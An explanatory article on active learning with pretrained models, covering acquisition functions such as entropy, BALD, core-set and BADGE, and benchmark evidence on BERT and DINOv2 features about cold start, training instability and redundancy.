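# Why active learning often loses its advantage over random sampling on pretrained models

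## How active learning works, and what a pretrained model changes

Active learning is a way of training a machine learning model in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. It is a form of supervised learning, where a model learns from examples paired with correct answers, called labels. A label might be the name of the animal in a photograph, the star rating of a product review, or a note of which of two chatbot replies is better. Unlabelled examples are usually easy to collect, but labelling them takes human time, sometimes a lot of it. In speech recognition, for example, labelling one minute of audio word by word takes about ten minutes, and labelling its individual sounds takes nearly seven hours (Settles, 2009, *Active Learning Literature Survey*).

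If labelling some examples improves a model more than labelling others, then choosing examples well should produce a better model for the same labelling budget. The baseline for any such method is random sampling, which picks examples uniformly from the unlabelled collection. Random sampling needs no computation, and on average its examples have the same mix as the collection.

Many standard active learning methods were developed when models were trained from scratch. Developers now usually start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a very large body of text or images. On these models, the standard methods often do no better than random sampling, although some studies find that they reduce the number of labels needed several-fold.

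### The loop

Most research uses the pool-based form of active learning. It needs a pool of unlabelled examples, a model, people to supply labels, and an acquisition function, which is a formula that gives every example in the pool a score. In the general form that Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Survey of Deep Active Learning*, set out, the work goes round in a cycle:

1. Take a small seed set from the pool, usually at random, and have people label it.
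2. Train the model on all the labels collected so far.
3. Run the model over the rest of the pool and compute the acquisition function for each example.
4. Send the highest-scoring batch to the labellers, then move those examples from the pool to the training set.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough.

Random sampling runs the same loop with a lottery in place of step 3.

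Settles illustrates the benefit of active learning with 400 points in a plane, half from each of two overlapping clouds. A logistic regression, a classifier that here draws a straight line between the clouds, reached 70% accuracy with 30 randomly chosen labels. It reached 90% with 30 labels on the points where it was least certain, because those points lay close to where the line belonged. The gap was narrower on real text, where the same kind of model had to tell baseball posts from hockey posts. With 30 labels, it scored 81% with active learning and 73% with random sampling.

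With neural networks, the batch in step 4 is rarely a single example. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain that one label hardly changes a large network and that each round requires a full training run. The drawback of batches is that the algorithm must choose the whole batch before it receives any of its labels.

Researchers usually simulate the loop on a dataset that already has labels, hiding them and revealing each one when the algorithm selects its example. They can repeat this as often as they like, but a practitioner gets only one run. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* that changing the settings typically sends different examples to the labellers, so tuning an active learning method uses up the labels it is supposed to save.

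### Scores that use the model's predictions

A classifier gives each example $x$ a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for every class $y$. Uncertainty sampling picks the examples for which these probabilities look least settled. Write $\hat y_1$ for the most probable class and $\hat y_2$ for the runner-up. The three common versions of the score are then

$$\text{least confidence}(x) = 1 - p(\hat y_1 \mid x)$$

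$$\text{margin}(x) = p(\hat y_1 \mid x) - p(\hat y_2 \mid x)$$

$$\text{entropy}(x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log p(y \mid x)$$

The algorithm selects the examples with the highest least-confidence score, the smallest margin or the highest entropy. With two classes, all three rules select the example whose probability is closest to one half. With more than two, they can select different examples.

None of the three separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, since either may produce a probability of one half. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the model has seen too few labels of the relevant kind, so more labels would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however many labels are added, because the answer really varies, as when a photograph is too blurred to identify or competent labellers disagree.

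Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score that separates them. They called it Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. It considers many settings $\theta$ of the model's parameters, all of them plausible given the labelled data $\mathcal D$:

$$\text{BALD}(x) = H[y \mid x, \mathcal D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid \mathcal D)}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big]$$

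$H$ is the entropy from the formula above. The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference is large only when the plausible models each make fairly confident predictions that contradict one another, which is the situation a label can resolve.

Nobody can compute the full range of plausible models for a neural network, so practitioners usually approximate it with dropout. They switch off a random subset of the network's units on each pass and treat every pass as a separate model. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that even an exact BALD score measures only what a label would reveal about the parameters, which can be uncertain in ways that hardly affect the predictions anyone cares about.

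Four invented examples, with three classes and two plausible models, show how far the scores can diverge. For A, B and C, both models give the probabilities in the table. For D, one model gives (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and the other gives (0.18, 0.81, 0.01), and the table shows their average.

| Example | Class probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0 |
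| B | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 0 |
| C | 0.42, 0.39, 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 1.05 | 0 |
| D | 0.58, 0.41, 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

Margin sampling selects A, a near-tie between two classes. Entropy selects B, where the probability is most evenly spread, and least confidence selects C, where the best guess is weakest. BALD selects D, which ranks last on all the other scores. The averaged prediction for D has an entropy of 0.73, while the two models' individual predictions have an average entropy of 0.32, and the BALD score is the difference. If the doubt about A comes from a blurred photograph, its label would add little information, and skipping it is the right choice. But the zeros in the last column are only as reliable as the sample of models used to compute them, and two passes of a network with dropout could easily agree by chance.

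### Scores that use position

Another family of methods, diversity sampling, selects examples by comparing them with one another. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its feature vector, which the last layer turns into class probabilities. Diversity sampling uses the distance between two examples' feature vectors to measure how similar the examples are.

Core-set selection, from Sener and Savarese, chooses examples to label so that no example is far from a labelled one. The greedy version finds the pool example whose nearest labelled neighbour is farthest away, adds it to the batch, and repeats. Sener and Savarese justify this with a bound on the gap between the model's average loss on the labelled set and on the whole dataset. If the model fits its labelled examples perfectly and its loss changes smoothly across the feature space, this gap grows at most in proportion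 to the covering radius, the greatest distance from any example to its nearest labelled one. A new label therefore tightens the bound only if it shrinks the radius.

Typicality-based selection chooses examples from dense regions of the data. In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) define an example's typicality as the inverse of its average distance to its $K$ nearest neighbours, with $K = 20$ in their experiments. Ranking by typicality alone would fill a batch with similar examples, so their method, TypiClust, first divides the data into as many clusters as there are labelled examples plus new examples to label. It then takes the most typical example from each of the largest clusters that have no labelled examples. They designed TypiClust for very small budgets, and it can run before any labels exist.

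Core-set selection and TypiClust can pick different examples from the same pool. Suppose the feature vector is a single number, with A at 1.0, B at 1.2, C at 1.4 and D at 6.0. If an example at 0 is already labelled, core-set selection picks D, the point farthest from any label. TypiClust, with no labels yet and a budget of one, picks B, because B's typicality with $K = 2$ is 5, while D's is about 0.2. The distances don't show whether D is a rare case worth knowing about or a corrupted file.

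BADGE, the method that Ash and colleagues introduced, combines uncertainty with diversity. For every example in the pool it takes the model's own best guess $\hat y$ as if it were the true label, and computes the gradient that this label would produce in the last layer, meaning the direction and size of the change that training would make there. The part of the gradient that belongs to class $i$ is

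$$\big(p(i \mid x) - \mathbf{1}[i = \hat y]\big)\, z(x)$$

where $z(x)$ is the feature vector and the bracketed indicator equals 1 for the guessed class and 0 for the others. A confident prediction makes every one of these parts small, so the length of the gradient measures uncertainty while its direction reflects the content of the example. BADGE then builds the batch one example at a time, drawing each with probability proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. An example with a short gradient rarely gets in, and neither does a near-copy of one that is in already.

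### Frozen features and fine-tuning

A pretrained model contributes mainly its representation to a new task, that is, the feature vectors it computes. Training on web text or captioned photographs tends to produce similar vectors for inputs with similar meanings. A new task can use these vectors in two ways.

One way to use a pretrained network is to freeze its weights and train only a small classifier, usually a linear one, on the features it produces. Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues (2024) did this with DINOv2, a large vision model, in *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models*. They passed every image through the network once, stored the feature vectors, and ran 20 rounds of active learning on them, requesting an average of one label per class in each round.

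The other way is fine-tuning, in which the new labels also change the weights of the pretrained network. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) restarted from the original pretrained weights in each round and fine-tuned on all the labels collected so far. They stopped each run when the training loss had fallen to 0.1% of its starting value, so they did not need to set labels aside to decide when to stop.

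Whether the pretrained model is frozen or fine-tuned affects how much compute each round of active learning takes and whether distances between examples stay the same. Fine-tuning a large model every round takes so much compute that practitioners tend to select examples in big batches. *Towards Efficient Active Learning in NLP via Pretrained Representations* (2024) reports that selection on pretrained representations took little enough compute to pick texts one at a time, with little or no loss of accuracy compared with fine-tuning in every round. Zhan and colleagues note that when the whole network trains, the feature vectors change from round to round, so any method that relies on distances has to recompute them. With frozen features, the distances stay the same and are meaningful even before any examples are labelled.

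Pretraining helps diversity sampling by providing meaningful feature vectors from the start. Ash and colleagues, who trained their networks from scratch, found that diversity sampling seemed to work only when the network's architecture suited the data or the data were easy. In other cases, the feature vectors carried too little meaning, and core-set selection often did worse than random sampling.

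However, a linear classifier on frozen features may be less accurate than a fine-tuned model, and *Feature Alignment* (2024) reports that the gap varies between pretrained models. Results for frozen features therefore may not hold for fine-tuning.

### Counting the labels saved

Active learning methods are usually judged by label efficiency, which is the number of labels random sampling needs to reach a given accuracy divided by the number the method needs to reach it. If random sampling reaches 90% accuracy with 1,000 labels and a method reaches it with 400, the label efficiency is 2.5 and the method has saved 60% of the labels. A value of 1 means the method saved no labels, and a value below 1 means it needed more labels than random sampling.

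Papers report label savings in different units, so converting them to label efficiency makes them easier to compare. *LabelBench* (2023), a benchmark that combines active learning with large pretrained models and training on unlabelled data, reports as its best-known result a saving of more than 75% of labels on the image dataset CIFAR-10, a label efficiency above 4. *Plex* (2022) reports that margin sampling on a large pretrained image model matched random sampling's best accuracy with roughly 30% fewer labels, a label efficiency of about 1.4.

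Label efficiency also depends heavily on where on the learning curve it is measured. Suppose random sampling takes a model from 94% to 95% accuracy as the labels go from 1,000 to 2,000. A method that reaches 95% with 1,000 labels has a label efficiency of 2 but is only one percentage point more accurate than random sampling with the same number of labels. Earlier on the curve, random sampling might take the same model from 60% to 70% as the labels go from 50 to 60. A method that reaches 70% with 50 labels is ten points more accurate, but its label efficiency is only 1.2. Both numbers are therefore worth reporting. In Tamkin and colleagues' experiments, a label efficiency of 1.3 on Amazon reviews went with a gain of about one point in average accuracy, and an efficiency of 5 on Waterbirds, a set of edited bird photographs, went with a gain of eleven points.

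### Labels that compare two responses

In the alignment of language models, many of the labels are comparisons. A labeller sees a prompt $x$ and two responses and says which is better, and the result is a preference pair. The standard way to turn such pairs into a training signal is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r$ and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

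$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward advantage of 2 gives about 0.88.

A reward model is a network that learns to output $r$. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, which pushes the score of the preferred response $y_w$ in each pair above that of the rejected response $y_l$. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with higher rewards, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for diverging from a reference copy of itself.

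Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The language model that best solves the penalised problem satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the reference copy. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Write $s(x,y)$ for what remains, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Putting $s$ into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of $r$ gives the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

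$$-\log \sigma\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training on this loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning.

In active learning, a preference pair is an example with two classes. Houlsby and colleagues treated preference pairs this way in 2011 to extend BALD to preferences. With only two classes, least confidence, margin and entropy all select the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to even. People often disagree about these pairs, so the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty matters more here than in image classification.

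### Two opposite expectations

Pretraining reduces the number of labels that every selection method needs, including random sampling. In Gupte and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features reached 48.0% accuracy with 100 randomly chosen labelled images, 78.8% with 400 and 86.0% with 800. At 800 labels, an average of eight per class, 14 points of error remain, and better selection will not remove all of it. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretraining may also leave language models little room to benefit from careful data selection afterwards. In its experiments with preference pairs, active selection was only negligibly better than random sampling.

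Pretraining could equally make active learning more effective, because an acquisition function works from the model's predictions and feature vectors, and pretraining improves both. Tamkin and colleagues argue that a pretrained model already represents traits such as shape and colour separately. If it has seen labels only for red squares and blue circles, it should be uncertain about a blue square, whose label would show whether shape or colour matters. They found that active learning reduced the number of labels pretrained models needed on every dataset they tried, but gave no benefit or did harm when the same kind of network started from random weights.

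So a pretrained model may be better at choosing which examples to label but have less to gain from choosing well, and experiments have to determine which effect is larger. When selection fails to beat random sampling, there are five main candidate explanations, and several can be true at once. A better selection method could fix most of these problems, but it couldn't help much if labeling randomly chosen examples already captures nearly all of the possible gain.

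- With very few labels, the model's uncertainty is too crude to guide selection, a problem known as cold start.
- The highest scores go to collective outliers, groups of similar examples that the model finds hard and cannot learn from the labels on offer.
- Batches fill up with near-identical examples, and this redundancy wastes labels.
- The uncertainty estimates are unreliable, either because of poor calibration (the model's confidence does not match how often it is right) or because they mix epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty.
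- Pretraining has done so much of the work that any reasonable set of labels finishes the job.

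## Benchmarks on fine-tuned language models

Doubts about active learning on text predate the pretrained models now in use. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2018) compared it with random sampling on four text classification datasets: movie reviews, customer reviews, sentences labeled subjective or objective, and TREC, a set of questions in six categories. The models were a linear support vector machine (SVM), a convolutional network and an LSTM. The two neural networks started from pretrained word vectors but learned everything else from the labeled data.

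Each classifier selected examples by entropy or by disagreement within a committee of ten models, and the neural networks also used a version of BALD. The budgets were 10% (300 to 850 labels) and 20% of the pool. All results are averages over ten runs.

At least one acquisition function beat random sampling in 75% of the combinations of classifier, dataset and budget, but chance alone would produce a figure of about 72% if all the methods were equally good. Random sampling would then come first one time in four against three acquisition functions, and one time in three against the two available to the SVM. A practitioner also has to choose one method in advance, and individual methods beat random sampling in 60.9% of cases, nearly always by less than two percentage points. The best method varied between datasets, and even changing the pretrained word vectors changed the results noticeably.

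### Data that outlives the model

Labelled data often stays in use after the model that selected it has been replaced, so Lowell and colleagues also trained each classifier on examples that a different classifier had chosen. On text classification, these examples beat a random sample of the same size in only 37.5% of cases. With 20% of the customer reviews, the convolutional network scored 74.1% when trained on random examples, 74.8% on examples it had chosen itself and 71.5% on examples the LSTM had chosen.

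Active learning did better on named entity recognition, where a model marks the names of people, places and organisations in a text. It helped consistently on this task, and sentences chosen by one model also helped train others. When an older statistical tagger was trained on 10% of the OntoNotes dataset, randomly chosen sentences gave it an F1 score of 73.8 (F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its finds that are correct). The score rose to 75.5 when the tagger chose the sentences itself and to 75.4 when a neural network chose them.

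In *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023) considered it less settled whether selected data transfers between modern pretrained models than whether active learning helps the model that does the selecting. One way to reduce the risk that the data won't transfer is to use two closely related models. *Towards Computationally Feasible Deep Active Learning* (2022) describes a proposal to select examples with a distilled model, a small network trained to imitate a larger one, and then train the larger one on them.

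### BERT and its relatives

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models. It learned by predicting hidden words in a large body of text, and developers fine-tune it for tasks such as classification. Early trials of active learning with BERT were encouraging. *Fine-tuning BERT for Low-Resource Natural Language Understanding via Active Learning* (2020) reports an advantage with fewer than 1,000 labels on GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

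Schröder, Niekler and Potthast (2021) ran a more detailed comparison in *Revisiting Uncertainty-based Query Strategies for Active Learning with Transformers*. They fine-tuned BERT-large (336 million parameters) and DistilRoBERTa (82 million) on Lowell and colleagues' four datasets and AG News, a set of news articles on four topics. Each run began with 25 labels and added 25 at a time up to 525, and they repeated each run five times.

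Besides the three kinds of uncertainty sampling, they tested contrastive active learning, which picks examples whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of their nearest neighbours. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five datasets. "Whole run" is the area under the learning curve, which also counts accuracy in the earlier rounds.

| Method | BERT, final | BERT, whole run | DistilRoBERTa, final | DistilRoBERTa, whole run |
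|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 89.9 | 86.1 | 88.4 | 85.3 |
| Entropy | 90.9 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 85.6 |
| Margin | 91.4 | 87.3 | 90.2 | 86.4 |
| Least confidence | 91.7 | 86.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Contrastive | 91.6 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 85.2 |

At 525 labels, random sampling came last on every dataset with both models, by one to two points on average. Over the whole run the gap was smaller, and active learning did slightly worse than random sampling in two of the eight results. Active learning gained most of its advantage late, as the cold start explanation predicts. Schröder and colleagues describe random sampling as a strong contender in the early rounds.

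In the same experiments, BERT trained on 525 randomly chosen examples was already within 2.0 to 6.2 points of its accuracy with the full dataset (120,000 articles for AG News). The best active learning method closed about a quarter of this gap on movie reviews, a third on AG News and four-fifths on customer reviews. On TREC, it slightly exceeded the accuracy from training on all the data. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of active learning, because they use whichever method turned out best on each dataset.

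Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, found that active learning did worse than random sampling in 51.8% of their comparisons and lowered the F1 score by 0.7% on average. They tested four active learning methods against random sampling on five datasets, using pools of 20,000 texts and budgets that grew to 5,000 labels. They ran 350 configurations three times each.

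However, most of their experiments did not involve fine-tuning. Six of their seven classifiers were SVMs or random forests (collections of decision trees) trained on frozen features. The seventh was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Separating the two groups changes the picture:

| Classifier | Worse than random sampling | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers on frozen features | 59% of comparisons | −1.0% |
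| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 8% of comparisons | +1.0% |

Ghose and Nguyen, like Schröder and colleagues, find that active learning usually helps fine-tuned models, by about one point. Ghose and Nguyen suggest that a classifier trained as a single network may better identify informative examples, but note that RoBERTa's particular pretraining could also be responsible.

Poor calibration is unlikely to fully explain their results on frozen features, because they recalibrated the classifiers in every round and active learning still lost to random sampling. Better features did not help either. They compared two sentence encoders, networks that turn a sentence into a feature vector. Active learning did worse with MPNet than with the Universal Sentence Encoder, although MPNet ranks about 100 places higher on a standard benchmark of such encoders.

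Ghose and Nguyen also point out that even when active learning helps, practitioners cannot know in advance which method to use. In their experiments, margin sampling did worse than random sampling in 38% of comparisons, while a method that selects examples unlike those already labelled did worse in 70%. Results varied widely with few labels, but by 5,000 labels all the methods performed about equally well.

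### Unstable training

Fine-tuning on a few hundred labels is unstable. Two runs on identical data can reach quite different accuracy because the result depends on the random starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples. This variation can hide a real advantage of active learning over random sampling or make one appear by chance.

In Schröder and colleagues' experiments with BERT, random sampling averaged 92.1% on TREC, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points across the five runs, and entropy sampling averaged 93.2%. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so the 1.1-point gain could easily be chance. On AG News, the runs differed by only a few tenths of a point, so margin sampling's 2.0-point lead is convincing.

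Instability also affects which examples active learning selects. If one round of training goes badly, the resulting model still selects the next batch, and those examples stay in the training set permanently. Random sampling avoids this feedback because it doesn't use the model to select examples.

Small differences in experimental design can change which method performs better. Entropy sampling with a convolutional network on TREC, at roughly 500 labels, was 1.9 points worse than random sampling in a study by Lowell and colleagues and 4.8 points better in one by Schröder and colleagues. The studies used different word vectors and batch sizes. Lowell and colleagues also started with a random sample, while Schröder and colleagues started with the same number of questions from each category.

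Jukić and Šnajder (2022), in *Smooth Sailing*, tested how much of the problem comes from the way the model is trained. They compared five active learning methods with random sampling, training the model the same way in each comparison. They used the base versions of BERT and ELECTRA, a similar model, on five classification tasks drawn from TREC, AG News and the subjectivity dataset. Each run started with 100 randomly chosen labeled examples and added 50 at a time, up to 1,000 or 2,000. They ran each experiment five times.

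They varied three parts of the training:

- **Training length.** The model went through the labelled data either 5 or 15 times. Each pass is called an epoch.
- **Further pretraining.** Before any fine-tuning, the model practised predicting hidden words in the unlabelled texts of the task.
- **Early stopping.** Training usually stops when accuracy on a separate labelled set no longer improves. To avoid setting labels aside, Jukić and Šnajder instead measured how smoothly each layer's features relate to the labels. While the model learned well, the smoothest layers shifted towards the input. When this shift stalled for two epochs, they stopped training and went back to the last good version.

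The next table summarises their results for BERT. The scores are areas under the F1 learning curve, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over the five tasks. The last column counts how many of the 25 combinations of task and method were significantly better than random sampling.

| Training | Random sampling | Average gain from active learning | Significant gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs | 84.7 | 0.1 | 6 of 25 |
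| 15 epochs | 90.6 | 0.8 | 5 of 25 |
| 15 epochs, early stopping | 91.4 | 0.8 | 10 of 25 |
| Further pretraining, 15 epochs | 93.1 | 1.3 | 22 of 25 |
| Further pretraining, 15 epochs, early stopping | 93.8 | 1.1 | 25 of 25 |

Better training improved random sampling by nine points, while active learning never added much more than one. Anyone with a fixed labelling budget should therefore improve the training first, especially since these changes require no extra labels.

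Better training also made the benefit of active learning easier to detect. The average gain rose only from 0.8 to 1.1 points between the second row and the last, but the number of significant gains rose from 5 to 25. Early stopping made repeated runs more consistent, so instability had probably obscured a small but real advantage.

These results also count against the simplest version of the idea that pretraining leaves active learning nothing to gain. Further pretraining improved random sampling, yet the benefit of active learning grew slightly. A one-point gain this late on the learning curve can also save a fair number of labels. Jukić and Šnajder report average label reductions of 35% to 39% with further pretraining and early stopping, depending on the method. That is a label efficiency of about 1.6 if the percentages are shares of the labels random sampling needs, or about 1.4 if they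 are shares of the labels active learning needs.

### Choosing the first batch

Uncertainty sampling needs a trained classifier, so the first batch is usually random. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (Yuan, Lin and Boyd-Graber, 2020) proposes using BERT's pretrained language model to choose that batch instead. The method, ALPS, selects sentences containing words that BERT predicts poorly, on the theory that these sentences contain material its pretraining did not cover.

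For a sentence $x$ with words $w_1, \dots, w_l$, ALPS works as follows:

1. Run the sentence through BERT and pick 15% of its words at random.
2. For each of these words, compute the surprisal, $-\log p(w_i \mid x)$, where $p$ is the probability BERT gives to the word that is actually there. Set the value for all other words to zero.
3. Treat the list of values as a vector and scale it to length 1.
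4. Group the vectors of all sentences in the pool into as many clusters as there are sentences to label, and choose the sentence closest to the centre of each cluster.

As in TypiClust, the clustering is meant to keep the batch varied, but it is not obvious why this should work. Each number in the vector corresponds to a position in the sentence, so two sentences are close when their surprising words appear in the same positions, even if they are about different subjects.

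Yuan and colleagues tested ALPS on news articles, two sets of film reviews and sentences from medical abstracts. They labelled 100 sentences per round for ten rounds and repeated each experiment five times. On the news and film datasets, ALPS was more accurate than random sampling, entropy and BADGE in the early rounds, and the methods' accuracies converged later. On the medical abstracts, ALPS was about as accurate as BADGE but took 24 minutes per round, compared with 70 for BADGE.

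Since ALPS never uses the classifier's predictions, it can also choose all the examples at once. Choosing them in one round instead of ten made no significant difference to accuracy, which with 1,000 labels was 82% on one of the film datasets and 84% on the medical abstracts either way. This makes ALPS practical for teams that want to send out a single labelling job.

The early advantage is less certain than it looks from the average curves. Yuan and colleagues trained for only three epochs, fewer than Jukić and Šnajder used in their least stable setting. With 200 labels, three epochs update the model's weights about 20 times, and accuracy on the film dataset had a standard deviation of three to four points across runs.

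### Rare classes

Most of these benchmarks, including four of Ghose and Nguyen's five datasets, have classes of similar size. In practice, the class people want to find is often rare. A moderator may be looking for a few abusive messages among thousands of harmless ones, and a random sample would contain hardly any of the abusive ones.

Active learning has a larger advantage when classes are imbalanced. Ein-Dor and colleagues (2020) found that random sampling was less effective with BERT in this setting. Schröder and colleagues cite this finding, and their own results are consistent with it. On TREC, the only imbalanced dataset of their five, the best active learning method beat random sampling by 4.7 points with BERT, compared with 0.9 to 2.3 points on the other datasets.

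But imbalance also makes the choice of method more important. Over the whole run on TREC, contrastive active learning was 4.0 points better than random sampling, and entropy was 3.9 points worse. On medical abstracts, which are also imbalanced, Yuan and colleagues found that entropy had the lowest accuracy of all methods. They attribute this to uninformative uncertainty estimates in the early rounds. A model that has seen few or no examples of a class has little basis for estimating its uncertainty about that class.

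Stable training reduces the risk that active learning does worse than random sampling. In Jukić and Šnajder's experiments on the six-class version of TREC, the five active learning methods ranged from 4.0 points worse than random sampling to 4.3 points better after 5 epochs. With further pretraining and early stopping, all five were between 1.0 and 1.5 points better.

The starting set also matters. The rarest category in TREC makes up only 1.6% of the questions, so a random set of 25 would include none of them about two times in three. Schröder and colleagues avoided this by starting with a balanced set, which they could do because they already had the labels. A practitioner without labels would have to find the first rare examples another way, such as a keyword search.

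Wankmüller (2022), in *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems*, studied social science tasks in which the relevant texts are rare: finding tweets about refugees, posts that insult disabled people and news articles about crude oil. With 1,000 labels, classifiers trained with active learning had F1 scores 0.19 to 0.48 higher than keyword lists, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that improvement comes from having a trained classifier, so the difference does not measure active learning's advantage over random sampling. Rare cases also helped explain the gains that Tamkin and colleagues found, since their pretrained models picked out unusual product categories.

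### Newer training methods and language models as selectors

The models in these benchmarks are tiny by current standards, and developers often adapt larger ones with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small set of added ones. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (Jukić, 2025) reports that this method consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning when labels were scarce, especially when combined with active learning. The adapted models' features also stayed closer to those of the original model than with ordinary fine-tuning. This fits the earlier finding that active learning works better when training is stable.

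In *ActiveLLM* (2024), a large language model reads unlabelled texts and chooses which ones people should label for a smaller, BERT-like classifier. The large model doesn't need any labels to start, so this is another possible solution to the cold start problem. *ActiveLLM* gives two reasons for not using the large model to classify the texts itself. Running it on every text can be too expensive, and some organisations cannot send their data to an outside provider.

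The main difficulty was that the chat models tended to lose track of the task or failed to compare the texts properly when the prompt contained too many of them. A pool of 20,000 texts, like the ones Ghose and Nguyen used, would therefore have to be reduced first. If that is done at random, the chat model can select only from the rare examples that remain.

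## Benchmarks on image features: cold start and redundancy

Experiments on frozen image features avoid much of the instability that complicates results with BERT. This makes it easier to compare many selection methods under the same conditions and to change one part of a method at a time.

Gupte and colleagues compared ten active learning methods with random sampling in experiments with DINOv2, averaging results over five random seeds. Each round added an average of one label per class. Their main datasets were CIFAR-100, Food101 (photographs of 101 dishes), ImageNet-100 (100 classes from a large photo collection) and DomainNet-Real (photographs in 345 classes).

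Their results on CIFAR-100 show that the accuracy of entropy sampling depends heavily on how a method fills its batches. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Every method started with a batch of 100 random images, which gave 48.0% accuracy. In the last two columns, the method still looks for high-entropy images but uses clustering to avoid putting similar images in the same batch. Dropout adds random noise to the classifier's uncertainty.

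| Labels | Random sampling | Entropy | Entropy with clustering | Entropy with clustering and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 64.5 | 58.0 | 74.6 | 79.4 |
| 400 | 78.8 | 70.4 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| 800 | 86.0 | 81.4 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| 1,600 | 89.2 | 87.8 | 91.3 | 91.4 |

With 200 labels, plain entropy sampling was 6.5 points less accurate than random sampling, while the version with clustering and dropout was 14.9 points more accurate. By 1,600 labels, the gaps had narrowed to 1.4 and 2.2 points.

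### Choosing a better first batch

If cold start is the problem, a better first batch should help. Gupte and colleagues chose the first batch with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They divided the CIFAR-100 images into 100 clusters by their feature vectors and labelled the image nearest the centre of each cluster. Accuracy after the first round rose from 48.0% to 72.4%. On the other three datasets it rose by 22 to 26 points.

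Much of this gain probably comes from covering more classes. A random sample of 100 images from 100 equally common classes misses about 37 classes on average. The classifier cannot recognise a class missing from its training sample, so its accuracy cannot exceed about 63%. Reaching 72.4% requires the clustered batch to contain more than 72 classes on average.

The benefit may fade because, by the same arithmetic, fewer than two classes are still missing on average after 400 random labels. The clustered start improved random sampling by 13.6 points at 200 labels, 3.7 at 400 and 0.4 at 800, and made no difference at 1,600. Chandra and colleagues (2020) had found that the choice of first batch hardly mattered, but Gupte and colleagues point out that those experiments started with about as many labels as their own finished with.

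Entropy sampling did worse than random sampling even with a good first batch. From the clustered start, entropy sampling reached 78.8% accuracy with 400 labels and 84.0% with 800, while random sampling reached 82.5% and 86.4%. From the same start on the other three datasets, entropy sampling also did worse in every round after the first for which figures are available. Cold start therefore explains part of entropy sampling's poor early accuracy, but not why it does worse than random sampling.

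### Keeping similar images out of the batch

Redundancy explains more of the lost advantage. Suppose the classifier has never seen a labelled orchid. It may spread its probability across many classes for every orchid in the pool, so dozens of them rank among the most uncertain images. One or two labels would resolve most of that uncertainty, but the algorithm chooses the whole batch before it receives any of the batch's labels.

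To prevent this, Gupte and colleagues shortlisted the most uncertain images, taking 50 times as many as they needed. On CIFAR-100, this meant 5,000 images out of about 50,000. They then divided the shortlist into 100 clusters and labelled the image nearest each centre. Clustering alone added 16.6 points to entropy sampling at 200 labels and 15.9 at 400. Dropout added another 4.8 points at 200 labels but less than half a point afterwards.

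The effect was similar on the other three datasets. With an average of eight labels per class, plain entropy sampling was 9 to 11 points behind random sampling, but with clustering and dropout it was one to three points ahead. These runs all began with a random batch, so fixing the cold start was not enough to make entropy sampling beat random sampling, but fixing redundancy was.

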